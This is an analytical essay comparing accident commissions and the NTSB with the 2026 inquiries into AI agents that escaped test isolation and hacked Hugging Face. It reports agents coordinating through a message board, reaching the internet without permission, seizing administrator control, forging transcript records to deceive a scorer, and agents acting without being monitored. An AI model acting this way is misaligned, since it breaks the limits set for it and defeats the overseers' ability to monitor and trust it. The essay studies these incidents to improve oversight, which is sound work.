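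The argument that followed was mostly about ADS-B In, which shows pilots the traffic around them. Aircraft in busy airspace do not have to carry it, although they must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that the Black Hawk was flying without ADS-B Out because of security concerns. But ground stations can relay radar positions to aircraft that have ADS-B In.

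In a simulation by the NTSB (2026), ADS-B In would have given the jet's pilots a first warning 59 seconds before the collision and another at 35 seconds. According to the president of the pilots' union, they had 19 seconds to spot the helicopter. The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In since 2008, but the FAA had never required it.

### Whether the House bill carried out the recommendations

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, before the NTSB had finished its investigation. The bill would have made the FAA require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on every aircraft that already had to carry ADS-B Out. In February 2026, House committee leaders introduced a broader bill, the ALERT Act, intended to address all 50 recommendations. It also covered helicopter routes and air traffic controller training, but it left the equipment rule to negotiations with the industry and allowed alternatives.

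The NTSB objected to the House bill within days. After a newspaper cited an unnamed NTSB official who supported it, the agency's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, wrote that anyone who said the bill fully addressed the recommendations was "flat-out wrong", according to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*. On 26 February Homendy and Graham (2026), with two other members and three senior staff, wrote to the committees that the bill would address only a few recommendations and that they could not support it. The agency also published a comparison of the bill with its recommendations.

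A disbanded commission cannot do this, which is why the Stafford-Covey panel had to work out for itself what the Columbia Board had meant.

The ROTOR Act failed in the House the same month. The Pentagon had endorsed it in December but withdrew its support days before the vote, citing costs and security risks. House leaders brought up the bill under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and it fell one vote short. As with the Kemeny Commission's proposals on construction permits, most of those voting were in favor, but the voting rule required more than a simple majority.

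House leaders then rewrote the ALERT Act with the NTSB's technical help. In March, the agency accepted in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new text would require the government to take actions that, "when completed, would address our recommendations". The transportation committee approved the bill by 62 to 0, and the House passed it by 396 to 10 on 14 April.

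The pilots' union withheld its support because the bill did not require airliners to have a full warning system built around ADS-B In. The bill also allowed portable receivers as an alternative, according to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*. Families of the victims argued that the technology the bill relied on was not ready for the market, so companies would ask for waivers and Congress would face pressure to grant delays, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. The bill also exempted fighters, bombers, drones and some other military aircraft.

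The NTSB's endorsement was accurate but limited by the phrase "when completed." The FAA would still have to write the rule, and it had declined to write one for 18 years. The critics therefore had good reason to want the requirement itself in the law, where the FAA could not weaken it.

On 17 November 2026 the House and Senate transportation committees agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026). The committees had not settled what the military would have to do, and in early December there was still no final bill.

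### The Army's request to fly again

The FAA suspended Army training flights near the airport in May 2025, after two passenger jets had to abort their landings because a Black Hawk came too close. In November 2026 the Army briefed the NTSB on a plan to resume them. Homendy said flights could begin as early as 1 December. She and Senator Maria Cantwell, who helped write the ROTOR Act, objected publicly.

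On 30 November the Army told lawmakers that it would wait. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reports that the Army now hopes to start in January, and that the head of the FAA had not yet received a formal request. The senators' objections may have mattered as much as Homendy's, and the delay could be short. Still, 22 months after the accident, the investigators were in office to comment on the restart and an outside regulator had to approve it, whereas neither was the case when the shuttles returned to flight.

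### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest digital precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which proposals for an AI investigation body often cite. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers had entered federal agencies' networks through software made by SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 with 15 members, who were senior government officials and security specialists from private companies. Biden had ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion, but the department instead had it review a flaw in the widely used software Log4j.

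The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, published in April 2024, concerned an intrusion into Microsoft's email service the previous summer. Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft digital key and used it to forge the credentials that open mailboxes. They read the email of more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The State Department, one of Microsoft's customers, noticed the intrusion before the company did.

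The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had learned that it had no evidence for its public explanation of how the hackers got the key, and the board criticised the company for leaving that explanation uncorrected for months. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before Congress that June, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security.

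Microsoft cooperated with the review, but it could have refused because the board had no subpoena power. A company that sold less to the government might have refused. The Kemeny Commission also lacked subpoena power until Congress granted it. The cyber board also relied on industry specialists, which created conflicts of interest. Its deputy chair, who worked for Microsoft's rival Google, stood aside from this review.

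In January 2025, on President Trump's first day back in office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had been investigating how Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks and never published a report on it. The department does not appear to have named replacements, and the board may no longer formally exist.

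### Permanent and temporary bodies compared

A permanent board starts work sooner than a commission but usually takes longer to finish. The table shows the number of months from the accident, or from the discovery of the Microsoft intrusion, to the final report.

| Inquiry | Type of body | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Commission | 7 |
| Challenger | Commission | 4 |
| Columbia | Commission | 7 |
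| Microsoft intrusion | Cyber Safety Review Board | 10 |
| Collision near Washington | NTSB | 12 |
| 737 MAX fuselage panel | NTSB | 18 |
| Baltimore bridge collapse, 2024 | NTSB | 20 |

A commission can put all its staff on one accident, whereas the NTSB spreads about 400 employees over all its cases. Commissions also usually start with a deadline. The NTSB partly makes up for its slowness by issuing urgent recommendations before an investigation ends. It issued them five weeks after the Washington collision, while the Columbia Board's first recommendations took more than two months.

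A permanent board's clearest advantage is its memory of earlier accidents and recommendations. The NTSB could connect the collision to advice it had been giving since 2008. A temporary commission has to learn its subject from the beginning, and the Columbia Board recovered the history of Challenger partly because Sally Ride had served on both panels. But investigators need to work on accidents regularly to stay skilled, and spaceflight and nuclear power, unlike aviation, fortunately have too few for that.

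Independence depends largely on who chooses the members and when. The NTSB's members take office before anyone knows what they will investigate, so nobody can pick them to suit a particular accident, as NASA could when it chose the Columbia Board's chairman. The law lets a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in May 2025 Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, who then sued.

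Commissions attract more public attention at first, because a president's decision to appoint one is news and each commission has a single subject. Most NTSB reports attract hardly any. But after the Washington collision, Homendy could comment publicly whenever the subject returned, from the bill in February to the Army's plan in November, whereas a commission has no spokesman once it has closed.

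A commission is difficult to abolish in practice because it needs to last only a few months, while a standing body has to survive many budgets and changes of president. The NTSB lost 29 of its 445 employees in about a year through departures and a federal hiring freeze, but only Congress can repeal the law that established it. No such law established the cyber board, so a new administration could dismiss all its members in a day. In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it a limited subpoena power, but Congress did not act.

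## How the AI incidents of 2026 were investigated

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own, running programs and using other software. These agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and no person had told them to attack Hugging Face. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which might once have reviewed such an attack, no longer had any members. OpenAI did its own investigation and invited three outside researchers to examine part of the attack.

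### The attack and the warnings before it

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some tasks were impossible. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages, then reached the internet and looked for anything that might help. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

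Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network three days later and disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026). On 30 July its rival Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had configured wrongly, in incidents going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

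OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI traced the agents' messages back to 12 May, when one agent left a note asking others for a missing file. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced the activity to the same kind of test and to the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

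A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. The leaders handling the outage did not realise that the agents were communicating, or what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this part of the company's report. The episode resembles the stalled warning before Three Mile Island.

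### The terms of the outside inquiry

On 28 July METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published a proposal for investigating AI incidents. Companies would record incidents systematically and submit the worst to a deeper inquiry, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The next day METR and a similar organisation, Redwood Research, agreed terms with OpenAI for such an inquiry.

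That agreement set the inquiry's task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists its seven questions. The investigators had to find out which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed.

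The agreement left out three subjects that METR had proposed: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The three researchers could not widen their inquiry as the Rogers Commission had, because they had agreed with OpenAI to limit it to the seven questions.

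OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because agents first gained administrator control of the internal service that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. This left out the warnings in May and the six days after 13 July in which agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. In practice nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

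The table compares the inquiry with the Columbia Board, which had also begun as the creation of the organisation it was investigating.

| | Columbia Board, 2003 | METR and Redwood, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 13 members and more than 120 staff | 3 |
| Time | Nearly 7 months | 6 days on site; report after 4 weeks |
| Scope | NASA's charter, which the Board got rewritten | Seven agreed questions, within dates OpenAI chose |
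| Access | Could impound NASA's property and records | Could ask OpenAI for data |
| Publication | The Board decided what to release | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, joined under a contract with METR. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

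The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site, from 29 to 31 July. For this visit and the next, they had about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the selection was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. According to Greenblatt, the larger set greatly changed their understanding of what the agents as a group were trying to do. A two-day inquiry would therefore probably have been misleading, and OpenAI deserves credit for extending it.

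OpenAI used its right to remove information from the published report. The investigators had given the company a private report with more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and it let them publish thirty. They paraphrased some of the others. They also negotiated a statement at the front of the published report saying that, except where marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

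Concern about future access may be a less visible but more important influence. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The Kemeny and Rogers commissions did not have this weakness, because their members did not need the agencies they criticised to invite them back.

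### A model as the investigators' assistant

The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board. There were also about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The three investigators could not read all of this in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked what they could by hand. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

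The model made mistakes, and the investigators took a while to notice some of them. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's software under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

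GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The NASA teams that helped the Rogers Commission had at least excluded people involved in the launch, but these investigators used instances of a model they were investigating. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it. Using another company's model would have avoided this particular conflict, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

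The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, investigators found that the record showed one command when the agent had run another. These were all small, obvious experiments. The agents wanted to deceive the program that would score their test, and rarely showed any wish to deceive people. But the investigators could not rule out more skilful forgeries, which would have been harder to find.

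The investigators tested how complete their evidence was by taking 100 messages at random from the message board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. The Columbia Board could not have made such an estimate about its interviews, because nobody knew how many relevant conversations had taken place at NASA.

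### What the two reports concluded

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report was 37 pages long and the investigators' report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Neither side had verified the other's account. OpenAI drew on the investigators' work, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

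Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attacking agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

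The investigators' most useful correction was to OpenAI's account of the agents' motive. In July OpenAI had said that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents already knew how to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to reject any they had obtained by cheating. Of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and obtaining solutions or records for about 30 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the agents into these groups, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail.

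OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack gained the agents nothing. The company's later account describes this worry about the scorer but still lists looking up solutions online as a primary cause. The difference affects the remedy, because a company that thinks its agents were looking for answers might try to hide the answers better, which would not have stopped agents that already had them.

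OpenAI was fairly frank about its own failings. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it admitted that it had not applied the safeguards protecting its public products to these internal tests. It already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it estimated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. Its agents had rarely given up on a task, and it now planned to reward them for stopping when a task was broken or impossible.

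These are mostly proximate causes. An account of the organisational causes would explain why staff let the run continue on 27 June, why tests resumed on 7 July and who had the authority to refuse. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a quicker response, and said it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This looks like a sensible response to the decision of 27 June, but no outsider has published an account of how that decision was made. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's understanding of the attack, but it was working as OpenAI's adviser.

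OpenAI also assessed the extent of the damage itself. In late July the company said its agents had used accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the incident, and on a few more during other tests. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI found these cases in a wider review and most may have been minor, but nobody outside the company had been asked to count them.

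Jackson and Ford thought OpenAI deserved credit for inviting respected researchers, but objected that the company, which had a financial interest in the result, "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* at LessWrong, an online forum, blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators, and wanted it to allow "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence. Failing that, the commenter thought Congress or another legislature should consider making such investigations compulsory for incidents above a certain severity.

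The investigators partly agreed. Cotra wrote that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite outsiders or share data voluntarily. In a summary for Redwood with the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) listed what the inquiry had not covered, but called OpenAI's release of transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning an excellent precedent. That seems right, since few accident investigators have had a written record of what hundreds of participants were thinking at the time. The choice of dates and the exclusion of the company's own decisions would be poor precedents.

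### The pauses and restarts

OpenAI paused particular kinds of work, mainly reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It kept selling its existing products and never shut down as the shuttle program did. The table lists its decisions alongside the reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI halts some research use of its most capable models and begins to restore it case by case |
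| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra, its next major model |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that restart |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after another incident |
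| 1 October | Training resumes |
| 22 October | METR and Redwood report weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces the October restart |

The Hugging Face attack was only one reason for the summer pauses. Astra played no part in it, but OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Those rules required OpenAI to slow down until it had better safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

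On 18 August, OpenAI gave both Astra and Hugging Face as its reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said the extra security had cost a great deal and delayed research. Monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

The outside inquiry does not appear to have been a condition of the August restart. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the decision to new safety and security requirements for the training environment, which the company wrote and judged itself. It does not mention METR or Redwood when explaining the decision. The investigators could not have certified the requirements, because their agreement excluded safeguards and repairs.

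The reports came out on a Wednesday, training restarted that Friday, and OpenAI announced the restart the following Tuesday. The two-day gap does not prove that OpenAI ignored the findings, since it had seen private versions of the report and used them in its own. But it left the public no real chance to respond. The Stafford-Covey panel had at least named the conditions NASA had not met before the shuttle flew in 2005.

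Anthropic's pause was even harder to follow from outside. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. The public learned of the pause and its length from the company afterwards.

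In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The August requirements were meant to prevent this, although OpenAI said it had contained the incident. The company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found. It said none of the agents had found an easy way out that its monitors would have missed.

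This was a harder test than reviewing paperwork, and the company disclosed unflattering results. But it again designed the test and judged the outcome itself, and it announced the restart three weeks after the event. METR and Redwood had meanwhile completed a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired all the flaws that affected its products' safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

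### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

The pilot review is some evidence that outsiders find more by examining a company's defences than by studying one accident. In September the companies promised more access of this kind. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Accenture, a consulting firm, took the role at Anthropic, and OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

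On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

An evaluator working inside OpenAI in late May could have asked what the message board was for, two months before Wijk and colleagues arrived. But an embedded evaluator depends on the company's goodwill even more than a visiting investigator does. METR worried in a footnote that criticism might lose it the next invitation, and an embedded evaluator faces that risk every day. It is also awkward for METR to be both a resident evaluator at OpenAI and the most likely investigator of the company's next accident. The NTSB avoids this problem because it does not supervise airlines.

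### Public inquiries

Government inquiries into the companies began separately. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He can ask about matters that OpenAI kept out of the METR inquiry, such as who allowed the tests to resume, but he may have less technical help than the researchers OpenAI invited.

On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, which METR and Redwood could not. But it is a law enforcement agency, and it usually produces a case or a settlement rather than a public account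 of how an accident happened.

No government appears to have appointed an accident commission for the AI incidents by early December 2026. An inquiry would have carried little of the political risk that makes leaders reluctant to appoint one, because private companies, not the president's own officials, had run the tests that went wrong. But there was less pressure for an inquiry than after the three American accidents, because nobody is known to have died or fled their homes in the AI incidents and OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

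## What an AI accident commission would need

Proposals to investigate software failures as governments investigate plane crashes go back at least ten years. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a national algorithms safety board modelled on the NTSB. He also wanted independent experts to review important systems before deployment and monitor them in use. The United States never created that board, and its closest equivalent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, lost all its members in 2025.

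Most of the 2026 proposals concern regular outside checks on AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls for auditors with deep access to confidential information to review companies periodically and after serious incidents. A commission would need similar access, but its work would begin with an accident, and it would owe the public an explanation.

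### Deciding which incidents count

Three Mile Island and Challenger obviously deserved inquiries, but an AI incident may leave no visible damage, so lawmakers would have to decide in advance what triggers an inquiry. They could start from existing laws on incident reporting, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest. California's SB 53 covers a few catastrophic cases. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens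 outside a test of that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted California's definition.

The Hugging Face attack would not clearly meet either definition. Nobody is known to have died, and lawyers could argue for months about whether the agents raised the risk of a catastrophe by tampering with their own records. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used equivalent.

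The number of reported incidents would be a poor trigger. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that a count can rise because journalists pay more attention or more people use AI, even if the systems are no more dangerous. They searched a public database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries summarised many conversations, and they estimate that the 12 entries represented between 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations.

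California's definition is a better model because it covers dangerous acts as well as injuries. A law could list acts that always lead to an inquiry, such as an AI system breaking into another organisation's computers or switching off the monitoring that records its behaviour. Such a list would make it harder for officials to avoid an awkward inquiry.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether the same failure in many copies of a model is one incident or many. A commission could sensibly treat it as one, because the copies share whatever in their training caused it, much as the two 737 MAX crashes involved the same software.

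A commission cannot work unless someone outside the company hears about the incident. In September OpenAI disclosed six cases of worrying behaviour by its models and announced a new system for publishing such cases, but the system is voluntary, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues note that the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure either.

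### Who appoints the panel

The president could appoint the panel by executive order, as Carter and Reagan did. Tama's research suggests this works better than waiting for Congress to agree on members. But only Congress can let a panel compel a private company to cooperate, and the Kemeny Commission waited six weeks for that power. Congress could avoid the delay by passing a standing law that sets out what triggers a panel, its powers and its membership rules. The president would then only have to choose the members by a deadline.

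The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress in July 2026, had some of what an AI accident commission would need. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would require incident reports and independent audits, create an emergency authority and override state law on three functions.

Brundage and colleagues would rely less on the government and more on private auditors, because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise or agility. A non-profit body, working under government-approved standards, would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, agree that governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise. But they warn that the industry's large role in writing Europe's AI standards could weaken those standards.

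Private auditors may well be better at routine checks. But after an accident, an auditor that had approved the failed safeguards would be investigating its own work, and the public would have reason to doubt any firm whose next contract depended on the company.

### Members without a stake

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in testing advanced models and independence among its criteria for evaluators. Independence rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially. Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows how hard it is to define independence. Anthropic pays for the firm's evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have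 no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would require people to wait before moving from a company to an auditor or from an auditor to a company. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a friendly auditor.

METR has fewer commercial ties, but by late November it had agreed to assess both OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside. A commission would therefore do better to call METR's staff as witnesses than to appoint them.

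An AI accident commission would have few independent specialists to choose from. It could take most of its members from accident investigation, computer security, law and academic research, and hire AI researchers full-time for the length of the inquiry.

### Powers to compel and to publish

A commission would need to subpoena records and take testimony under oath. Outsiders now enter AI companies on terms that the companies agree to, and these vary a great deal:

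- METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, working only from the report itself. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that it redacted nothing.
- METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a pilot review in July and August. They published a broad summary of a 61-page report and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.
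- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms.
- Six METR researchers have access at Anthropic close to that of employees. Anthropic cannot block their publications, and may ask for removals only in narrow categories such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

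OpenAI can also choose which employees some of its assessors interview, and in many cases approves the members of their teams, Mother Jones reported.

The last of the four arrangements is clearly the best, but good access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR also spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal research data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Critics want the full version to go at least to Congress, according to *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, from the Swedish news service Omni. A commission should decide for itself what to withhold, as the Columbia Board did, and give the complete report to the congressional committees.

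Testimony under oath matters because a company's first explanation may be wrong. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than unintended goals, and later backed away from that explanation.

Deciding what should happen to the testimony afterwards is harder. Engineers will say less if every statement can help someone sue their employer. But AI companies face few binding rules, so the threat of lawsuits is one of their main reasons to be careful. Brundage and colleagues face this problem in proposing "safe harbours", legal protection for people who do safety research and audits in good faith. They would protect only those who follow good practice, and they do not want to leave a gap in liability.

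An AI accident commission seems best served by the NTSB's compromise of keeping its report out of damages suits while still allowing the facts as evidence. Employees could then speak more freely about what went wrong, and the company could still be sued over what its systems did.

### Keeping the evidence

NASA locked up Columbia's data within hours. An AI company can lose evidence without meaning to, when an automatic process deletes old logs or an engineer updates a test. The law should therefore require companies to preserve four kinds of evidence as soon as a reportable incident occurs:

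- transcripts and logs of what the agents did, including any changes to their instructions or permissions
- the exact versions of the models involved, and the earlier versions that the company saved during training
- the training and test environments, including the program that scored the results
- records of who approved the work, what risks they assumed and whom the staff could alert

Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping most of the logs and the organisational records. A commission would also need earlier versions of the model, because the behaviour may have started long before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

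A commission should also be able to order a company to restore a deactivated model. OpenAI, for example, had deactivated the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A model that has attacked another organisation is dangerous to keep, so the restored copy should stay on isolated machines that few people can use.

The agents may also interfere with the records. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct from people. But he argues that companies should already treat the systems that record and display agents' actions as critical to security. One precaution would be to copy each log, as the system writes it, to storage that no agent can reach. Logs of customers' conversations raise privacy concerns, so the commission would need strict rules on who may read them.

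### Running the accident again

The Columbia Board's decisive test was a single shot of foam. If the model and its environment were preserved, an AI panel could repeat the same test on the same agents hundreds of times, then change one condition and see whether the attack still happened.

OpenAI has done some of this itself. According to Tom's Guide, it found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the public ChatGPT setup. An outside panel would have to run its own experiments to find out which part of that setup made the difference.

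An AI accident commission would need more than a copy of the model. In an October proposal, METR set out how outsiders could assess the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. Independent experimenters, it wrote in a passage quoted by Mother Jones, would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". In November OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work there would be less extensive than the proposal. A commission with legal powers could insist on the fuller assessment.

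A panel might reproduce an attack by a thousand agents in experiments and still not know why it began. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said afterwards that researchers lacked good ways to understand the aims of many agents working together.

An AI accident commission should state how much each finding rests on its own tests and how much on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. They place the best current practice at the first level and want the leading companies to reach the second soon, where auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to achieve this.

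The panel should also look for organisational causes. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, as saying that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about culture. He is one former employee, but both shuttle panels reached similar conclusions about NASA.

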